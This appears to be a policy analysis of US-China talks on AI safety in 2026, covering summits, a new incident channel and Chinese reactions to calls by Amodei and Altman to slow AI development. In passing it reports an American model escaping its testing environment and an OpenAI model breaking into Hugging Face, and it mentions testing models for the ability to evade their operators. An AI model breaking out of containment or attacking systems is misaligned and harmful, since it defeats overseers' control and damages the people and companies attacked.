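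Of the five levels of concession, these authors broadly support talks and early warning, and Cai and Xiao also support exchanges on testing. Cai's objection to audits would rule out many forms of verification. Geopolitechs describes a related problem that Chinese experts see with any inspection of AI. An inspector with access to a model's weights and code could collect secrets, but one who only observes the model from outside may be unable to confirm that a promise has been kept.

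Their demands also differ from the Chinese delegation's reported demand in Geneva. Cai, Xiao and Sun criticize technology restrictions or rivalry, but do not make looser chip controls a condition for talks. In September, Xiao (2026) made a smaller request in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asking governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

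### The first dialogue and the Washington summit

Chinese confidence seems to have grown between May and September. Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Xiao describes shock in Silicon Valley at how close it was to the best American models. Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies over claims that they had copied American models. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. That account is convenient for a government about to negotiate because it makes the Americans the side that needs something.

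The Chinese government said little about the talks. Quartz (2026) noted in July that the Foreign Ministry had not commented publicly on them since confirming them in May. In early September, Xiao complained that Beijing had still not published a clear agenda and that, as a result, the United States was shaping many of the proposed topics.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. On September 24, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, meaning the first of the new series. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

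The two presidents sounded far apart in public that day. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Yet when the visit ended, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

The two governments' texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are nearly identical. The White House called the subject "super intelligence," Trump's new name for AI. Beijing's English version kept the term AI, although the White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The White House said that the next exchange would occur by November, while Beijing's version said that it would occur in November.

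### How much the incident channel commits Beijing to

The channel is the furthest Beijing has gone with Washington on AI, but the governments announced it without explaining how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two governments define AI incidents together, share information routinely, agree on how to notify each other, and review incidents afterward. Without such rules, each government can decide for itself that an embarrassing accident does not count.

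A channel can also fail when a government chooses not to answer. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel also polled seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China. On average, they gave only two of twelve AI topics a better-than-even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people from unofficial AI dialogues were more hopeful about almost every topic. The poll had so few respondents that it mainly shows how wary veterans of past talks have become.

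The channel may also suit Beijing because the best-known accidents so far involved American systems. Ambassador Xie Feng cited one of them in a Newsweek interview published on September 30. According to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026), Xie said a Chinese open-weight model "came to the rescue" when an American model escaped its testing environment in July. Hugging Face, the company under attack, confirms the outline of this story. Its chief executive told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's attempts to use them for defense, so the team turned to a Chinese one.

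Xie's account of the Washington summit was otherwise warm. Xie confirmed that officials had held the first dialogue, that the next round would take place in November and that the two countries would set up the channel. Xie said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and avoid an arms race. In an interview before the May summit, Xie had similarly said that they should check the brakes before setting off. Xie did not propose any limits on development, although "brakes" might suggest that Beijing was open to them, and in the same month the Foreign Ministry had rejected American calls for a slowdown.

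Xie sounded like the representative of a country that considers itself an equal, and Beijing accepted the channel at about the same time, which is consistent with the confidence view. But if Xi and Wang already wanted an emergency channel by the 2023 Woodside summit, when China was behind, their confidence in 2026 cannot explain why they wanted one.

### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on November 19, during a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without trying to define it. Bessent said both leaders accepted that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America,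 but no written statement released after the talks included this point.

Bessent's version would extend the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to all military decisions. But each government could later deny having agreed, or say that "involved" meant very little. An understanding like this commits Beijing to less than the 2024 sentence, which took a year to negotiate with Biden.

Trump's and Xi's public positions had barely changed. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control.

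It is unclear whether officials held the promised November round of the AI dialogue. The September texts mention only an "exchange," so the two governments could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as that round. There is no known agreement from a separate meeting, and no public sign that the incident channel has begun operating. The evidence does not support calling the November round either a success or a Chinese refusal.

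The table places each result on the five levels of concession.

| Meeting | What Beijing agreed to | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A discussion of AI risks, with no joint result | 1: talks and joint statements |
| Lima, November 2024 | A statement on human control of nuclear weapons | 1: talks and joint statements |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new government dialogue | 1: talks and joint statements |
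| Washington, September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel, with no published rules | 2: incident channels |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Guardrails and human involvement in military decisions, according to American officials | 1 at most, since nothing specific is in writing |

Beijing made no concession on shared testing, verification or limits on development in the 2026 talks. But the US president opposes regulating AI, so he is unlikely to have pressed Xi for inspectors or a cap on training runs. The talks are therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a serious request for either.

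### Alarm at Mythos

Mythos is the simplest explanation for the timing of the May agreement. The Los Angeles Times attributes the revived contacts to alarm in both capitals. According to The Economist, Chinese state media were skeptical at first but then wrote of the model's "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities." Sullivan thought Chinese leaders now felt more urgency and had more at stake.

Mythos was also a setback for China in the AI race. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who attended the Geneva talks, said it had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair." Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The confidence view implies that such a setback should have made Beijing more resistant, yet Beijing agreed to a dialogue about six weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Fear of the technology seems to have outweighed any embarrassment.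 Having fallen behind, Beijing might also have wanted talks to restrain the leading country, though it did not use the occasion to ask publicly for limits on Mythos.

Fear cannot be the whole explanation, since Zhao Hai and Fu Ying had called for cooperation before anyone outside Anthropic's circle knew what Mythos could do. Chinese safety research had also improved, and Chinese officials who had called extreme risks academic in 2024 could now read about them in domestic research. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for these risks, and that Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's.

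### The trade truce

All three summits in 2026 dealt with trade as well as AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce, gain time and prevent new American tariffs and export controls while China's economy was struggling. In September the two governments agreed on a $30 billion tariff reduction, and in November they agreed to extend the truce beyond January. An AI dialogue was an easy way to make these meetings look productive.

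The choice of negotiators supports this explanation. Bessent discussed the incident channel with Chinese officials during preparations for the summit, and his main counterpart, He Lifeng, also leads China's trade negotiations. The commerce ministry announced the first round. MacCarthy and Schonander had urged both countries to send technical experts along with senior officials, because they blamed the failure in Geneva on a mismatch between delegations.

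If the AI talks depend on the truce, they could end with it. Beijing broke off climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. But it did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting when Washington tightened its chip rules three days beforehand, the kind of step Xiao had asked both sides to avoid. Beijing may have held back because it values the truce, or because China can better tolerate the controls as its own chip production grows. The truce cannot explain the nuclear statement, which Beijing agreed to in 2024, when there was no truce.

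### Washington changed too

The largest change between early 2026 and May 2026 was that the American administration, which had shown little interest in AI safety talks for over a year, suddenly wanted them. But shortly before the Beijing summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that almost no American policymakers favored formal discussions on AI governance with China.

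The American request had also changed. In Geneva in 2024, US officials raised China's misuse of AI. In 2026, Bessent spoke about terrorists and other non-state actors, who threaten both countries and whom Beijing can discuss without admitting fault. This fits the rival explanation that Beijing's response depends on what Washington asks for.

Chinese progress may have helped to change Washington's mind. According to Geopolitechs, if the United States reviews its most dangerous models before release and China does not, American companies lose time and their Chinese competitors catch up. Geopolitechs adds that keeping such models away from criminals is futile once a Chinese company publishes an equally powerful one. Both problems become pressing when China is months behind rather than years. Some Chinese observers take a more cynical view, that Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small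 and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

On this account, Chinese success makes agreements more likely by making the United States more eager for them, even if Beijing's resistance stays the same. Someone who counted agreements would find more of them as China caught up and might wrongly take this as support for the confidence view. McGuire's plan to widen the American lead before negotiating would then weaken Washington's own reason to negotiate, a drawback he does not discuss.

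The best remaining evidence for the confidence view is that chips no longer held up the talks. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so Beijing still wanted them, but it accepted the incident channel without getting them. This is a clear change from the reported refusal in Geneva, but less of a change from November 2024, when Beijing agreed to the nuclear statement without getting looser controls. Confidence may have made it easier for Beijing to treat chips and safety separately, but Beijing had already done so in 2024, when China was weaker.

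The timing within 2026 also suggests that Chinese progress may have lowered Beijing's resistance. American officials wanted a channel in May but got only a dialogue. They got the channel in September, after a summer of Chinese successes. If Beijing refused the channel in May, it had changed its mind by September. But there is no public record of a refusal, and the two sides may have run out of time in May. The Hugging Face incident, which happened between May and September, had also made the danger more obvious.

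### Safety work in parallel

Sheehan, at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes a way to make progress without asking either country to make concessions. In "AI safety in parallel," each government adopts the safety measures it thinks its own security requires, regardless of what the other does. The two governments meet to help each other do this well. They could warn each other of new threats and compare ways to test models for abilities such as evading their operators. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary.

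Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build stronger models, so Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable is probably worth sharing even with an adversary. If a technical exchange seems too risky, the two sides can discuss their general approach to testing instead.

The meetings would also let each government judge how seriously the other takes the problem. Sheehan does not expect Americans to believe a Chinese official who says that China is testing for some danger. But a detailed conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. Without that knowledge, each government may assume that its rival has abandoned safety to win the race, and feel pressure to do the same.

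This approach largely avoids the obstacle that the confidence view describes. In the invented example used earlier to compare the explanations, a China that trailed in AI rejected an incident channel mainly because of the political harm of seeming to yield. If China adopts a measure for its own reasons, that harm nearly disappears, and the measure becomes worthwhile without any progress in Chinese AI. The 2024 nuclear statement worked in roughly this way.

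MacCarthy and Schonander endorse the idea and would go slightly further, perhaps adding a commitment by the two governments to contact each other when something urgent happens. That would go about as far as the September agreement. Shared testing could follow, since Cai and Xiao support exchanges on methods and neither government would have to accept the other's results.

This approach could backfire if American officials learned from the talks that Chinese companies test their models as little as their publications suggest. The officials might conclude that American companies should hurry too. Sheehan concedes that parallel work could fall short, depending on how the technology develops. It is least suited to limits on development, because a government that slows its AI development alone falls behind, while it can test its own models more carefully whatever its rival does.

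## Beijing's rejection of American calls to slow AI down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and within two days China's Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering. When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman returned to the subject in November, senior Chinese advisers replied that development came first. Beijing's response is weaker evidence than it seems of how success in AI affects its willingness to concede, even though a slowdown is on the highest of the five levels of concession. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, and the American government had not offered Beijing a slowdown.

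### A slowdown and a longer lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea the same weekend. According to the Fortune article *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), Amodei also wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development.

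In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to hold Chinese AI companies back by not selling China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centers abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. He predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*).

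From Amodei's position, the two requests belong together because if China keeps going at full speed, the United States can slow down only until China catches up, and a longer American lead allows a longer slowdown. Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could while keeping their companies' lead. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

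Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that the essay contradicted itself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The essay's plan is consistent as an American strategy, but it gives Beijing very little reason to cooperate, since China would slow down and fall further behind.

### What the two ministries said

On Monday, September 14, a Reuters reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the essay, raising both the call for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. Guo answered in three sentences, according to the official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. He said that AI mattered to the well-being of all humanity, that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development, and that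 "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of good global governance.

Guo did not mention slowing down, Amodei or chips, so it is unclear which half of the question Guo was answering. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented the answer as a reply to the proposed curbs on China, while *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) presented it as a refusal to slow down. A later article, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), says the ministry accused the Americans of trying to preserve their technological supremacy, but Chinese commentators made that accusation, not Guo. Guo's answer was unfriendly, but it did not commit Beijing to refusing a slowdown on other terms.

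On September 9, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony" in AI. The text on the website of the party journal Qiushi shows that the ministry was answering a notice from the day before, in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Some reports present this harsher statement as a reply to Amodei's essay, and Stan describes it as the ministry's verdict on the essay, but the essay appeared three days after the statement.

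The statement is still a sign of Beijing's mood that week. The ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use, accused Washington of protecting a monopoly on computing power, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. It also said China was willing to hold constructive, professional talks on AI on an equal footing. Beijing was already angry about a crackdown on distillation before Amodei made it one of his requests, and it was keeping that dispute separate from the question of whether to hold talks.

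In July the ministry had sounded more confident. According to Xinhua, a spokesperson rejected threats of sanctions over distillation, saying that Chinese and American models were coming out very close together and that some Chinese models were already in the lead. This is the most direct official claim of near-parity from the months before the essay. But the ministry was defending Chinese companies against an accusation of theft, and a company cannot take the lead by copying, so the ministry had a reason to make China's position sound as strong as possible.

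### The state security minister's six risks

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own essay in China Cyberspace, a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. Internetua, a Ukrainian website relaying a Bloomberg report, says there was no sign that the timing was coordinated. Ministers' articles in official magazines also usually take longer than a day to prepare. Chen's essay is therefore better read as a statement of concerns Chinese security officials already had than as a reply to Amodei.

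The financial website JRJ published long extracts on the six risks. In them, Chen Yixin warned that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumors. He said new models such as Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were making cyberattacks cheaper and easier. He also said foreign spies could collect Chinese data with AI tools, and careless Chinese users were handing data to foreign AI products. He accused certain countries of using their advantages in basic theory, model design and computing power to monopolize the technology. He warned that AI was developing faster than the law and might amplify social prejudice. Finally, he said AI was changing warfare, as the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States had shown.

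Loss of control over AI, one of Amodei's main worries, is not among the six. A worldwide slowdown would also do little about most of the six. Propagandists and spies can use existing models, and a slowdown that kept the American lead would prolong the monopoly. Someone who accepted the minister's whole list could take AI risk very seriously and still want China to speed up.

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists Chen Yixin's proposals, which include a platform for monitoring AI risks, stronger security reviews, faster legislation, and more research into computing chips and software. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening of his text, which calls AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers and describes innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline requirement.

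Other officials in the same system took runaway AI seriously. On September 15, the day after Guo complained of fearmongering, the official magazine China Cyberspace published a long commentary on network security that cited two American events as warnings. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in August OpenAI had decided to slow part of the development of its Astra model, which might have crossed a "critical" safety threshold. The commentary treated the slowdown as a response to a real risk, and quoted Xi telling the Politburo to prepare for technology getting out of control.

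The same commentary suggests how a general slowdown would sound to Chinese officials. It approvingly quotes a slogan from a Beijing technology park that Xi visited in February: people cannot wait, stand by or slacken in seizing the opportunities of new technology.

### The argument in the Global Times

The Global Times, a party-owned newspaper, made the fullest Chinese case against a slowdown over three days in mid-September. Its main claim was that Americans want everyone to slow down because China is catching up. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that fast Chinese progress had made American companies nervous, and that a company struggling to keep its lead wants its rivals to ease off. On this account, the American officials who oppose a slowdown and the executives who want one both aim to keep China behind. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, added that Americans assume China would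 push them down if it took the lead, because they expect others to act as they would.

Other contributors emphasized money. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose technology seems likely to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure," which raises its valuation and puts competitors at a disadvantage. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Xiao's criticism matters most because Xiao has spent years arguing for cooperation with the United States on AI safety. If the essay put off Chinese readers like Xiao, it was unlikely to persuade more suspicious ones.

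In his essay, Amodei openly sought a wider American lead, which supports part of the argument. The claim that the call for a slowdown was a response to Chinese progress is weaker. Americans who feared AI were already asking for a slowdown in March 2023, when no Chinese model was close to the American frontier. That month, Musk and many researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the largest models.

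Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted only the others to do so. That prediction has not held up well. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its internal development and put itself at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's delay seems too long to be only a public relations exercise, since six weeks is about a sixth of the eight-month lead over China that McGuire estimated in May.

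Chinese engineers also objected. Shengyu Liu of DeepSeek wrote in a widely shared post that powerful AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could be trusted to make it so. Liu's objection concerns who controls the technology, so a slowdown run by a few American companies with closed models would look just as bad to Liu if DeepSeek were level with them.

### The Hong Kong forum

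In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei argued that AI's dangers depend heavily on the choices made by its builders and by the societies that govern it. He proposed principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. Altman published an essay the same day.

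Two days later, senior Chinese specialists discussed these ideas at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* gives a detailed account of the South China Morning Post's report on the debate. The best-connected speaker was Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," Gao said. He added that China should not restrict AI because of one concern or another, and that regulators should concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy.

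Gao allowed an exception for systems that can go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This covers much of what worries Amodei, since a model that builds its successor could well do both. They disagree about timing. Amodei wants to slow the whole field before such systems are common, while Gao would restrict only those systems, once they appear.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the panel, warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits set for it. If Xue is right, Gao's approach of having a rule only for dangerous systems could take effect too late, because the developer would discover that a model was dangerous only after it had misbehaved. Beijing could reduce this problem by requiring tests before and during training, but that would bring Gao's position closer to a limit on development.

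Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. Gong described AI as an engineering system that people build rather than an uncontrollable force of nature, and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

The comparison may allow for more restraint than Gong intended. Regulators must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, and they can ground a whole type of aircraft after an accident. In March 2019 China's aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the American authority did. A government that treated frontier models like airliners would sometimes have to stop their release, and certifying them would slow the industry even if nobody called it a slowdown.

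The panelists were much more open to smaller concessions. Gong wanted mandatory reporting of AI accidents, and urged China and the United States to agree on what counts as an accident and which ones they must report, so that their new incident channel would work. Advisers who dismissed a slowdown were helping to write rules that were missing from an agreement Xi had already made.

### Earlier Chinese support for restraint

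The refusals look surprising beside some earlier Chinese statements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has collected many of these statements. It chose them because they were promising, so they are not a representative sample.

The strongest Chinese support for slowing AI down comes from scientists. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and told the UN Security Council that July that AI might cause human extinction. On April 29, 2026, Zeng and Xue joined the American senator Bernie Sanders for a panel on the existential threat from AI. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that anyone could keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid a catastrophe, and Xue complained that existing international agreements were fragmented and not effective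 enough. Zeng's point supports slowing down, or even stopping, until that evidence exists, while Xue's supports better rules, which need not slow AI development.

Officials have been more guarded. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments." In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos against reckless competition among countries, and compared the danger to a gray rhino, a large and obvious threat that people ignore. In July 2026 Xi said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and that countries must keep refining their measures to prevent loss of control.

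None of these officials endorsed a slower pace of development. A stop button shuts down a system that has gone wrong, and a country can install one while building as fast as it can. Ding's warning comes closest, but Ding wanted the United Nations to produce robust rules and did not say they should limit the pace of development. Beijing therefore did not reverse its position in September 2026 and continued to favor control over AI systems, as it long had.

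This continuity fits neither view well. Zhang spoke when Chinese models were far behind American ones, Ding spoke the week DeepSeek released R1, and Xi spoke when the commerce ministry was about to claim that some Chinese models led the world. If relative strength had a large effect on Beijing's attitude to runaway AI, these statements should differ more than they do. Yi's level of worry did not follow the gap either, since it was the same in 2026 as in 2023.

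### Fear of lock-in or hope of overtaking

Beijing may be refusing because it expects to catch up or take the lead and does not want to give that up. Some evidence supports this reading. Ma told Chen Qingrui that the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress. George Chen, a consultant at the Asia Group, told Fortune that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the technological balance of power and does not need American permission to speed up or slow down. George Chen also thought young Chinese people increasingly believed that China was rising and America declining. That is one consultant's impression, but it agrees with the optimism in the surveys.

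The other reading is that Beijing refuses because it is still behind and a slowdown would keep it there. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, told the Global Times that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages. Chen Yixin's complaint about countries that exploit their lead in computing power and the commerce ministry's language about monopoly come from the same fear of being kept behind, which is reasonable given the chip figures.

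Both readings appear in the same newspapers and sometimes in the same article. An example with invented numbers shows that they are closer than they seem. Suppose the American lead equals six months of progress at American companies' current pace, and China is progressing 10 percent faster than the United States. The table shows the American lead after three years under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | American pace | Chinese pace | American lead after three years |
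|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No agreement | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 months |
| Both slow down by half | 0.5 | 0.55 | 4.2 months |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 6 months |
| The United States slows a little and chip controls slow China more | 0.8 | 0.7 | 9.6 months |
| Both accept a ceiling at the present American level | 0 | 1.1 until it reaches the ceiling | None |

Without an agreement, this China would overtake the United States after five years. If both slowed down by half, it would take ten. But if China were moving only as fast as the United States, the American lead would be six months in each of the first three cases, and China would lose no ground from an even slowdown or a complete stop. A country has reason to fear lock-in only if it would otherwise have gained on the leader. Both readings therefore assume that Beijing has some hope of catching up, but they differ on whether it would be satisfied with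 a draw.

Offering Beijing the ceiling would help to settle this, though nobody has done so. Under it, China would catch up in about five and a half months and then stop alongside the United States. Beijing should be interested if it mainly fears being stuck in second place, and should refuse if it is counting on winning. A refusal would need careful interpretation, because a ceiling requires verification, and Beijing might object to the inspectors rather than to stopping level with the United States.

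Events may provide other evidence. If a Chinese company clearly took the lead, fear of being locked in behind the United States would no longer be a reason for Beijing to refuse. The terms Beijing asks for would also be evidence, because officials have a reason to propose a fairer deal if they worry about lock-in but not if they expect to win.

So far the official texts contain more complaints about American advantages than predictions of victory, which slightly favors the lock-in reading. This is weak evidence, because Chinese officials have complained about hegemony for decades in many kinds of disputes, and a government that privately expected to win might use the same language.

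Gao's and Gong's reasons do not depend on either reading. Both think a general slowdown would sacrifice too much for the safety it would bring, and someone could think so whether their country was far ahead, level or far behind. In the sum used earlier to compare the explanations, they put a low value on the risk reduction. If Chinese leaders agree, Beijing would refuse even an equal ceiling, and a serious accident would do more to change its mind than any change in the gap.

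### A proposal without a government behind it

Amodei could not offer Beijing anything on behalf of the United States, and President Trump did not want to. On September 13 Trump said the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, and told an audience that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. If Beijing had agreed to slow down that week, it would have done so alone, which any government would refuse to do, whether it was confident, insecure or hoping to win.

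The proposal also came from companies with a stake in the result. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but does not want the AI industry to police itself. Even an American who shares some of Amodei's fears has these doubts, so Chinese doubts about Amodei's motives are poor evidence of how Beijing views limits on AI.

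Because the call for a slowdown came together with the chip controls, Beijing's reply doesn't show which one it was rejecting. The commerce ministry's statement of September 9 suggests that restrictions on Chinese companies would have drawn an angry answer even without a call for a slowdown. A better test would be an American government proposal that both countries slow down equally, with no new restrictions on chips.

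In the same month that the Foreign Ministry dismissed a company's call for a slowdown, Xi accepted an incident channel that the American government had proposed. China was equally strong in both cases, which gives some support to the explanation that Beijing's answer depends on what is asked and who asks. But the requests differed in who made them and in how much they demanded, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

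Beijing could easily have welcomed a slowdown in principle, on condition that Washington joined in and dropped its chip controls, and let Trump take the blame for refusing. Stalin did something similar in 1946, when he accepted international inspection in principle because outright opposition looked bad. Beijing did not try this, which suggests that it really disliked the idea or worried that someone might later hold it to its word. The timing may also have mattered, since Xi was due in Washington ten days later and had little to gain from siding with Amodei against his host.
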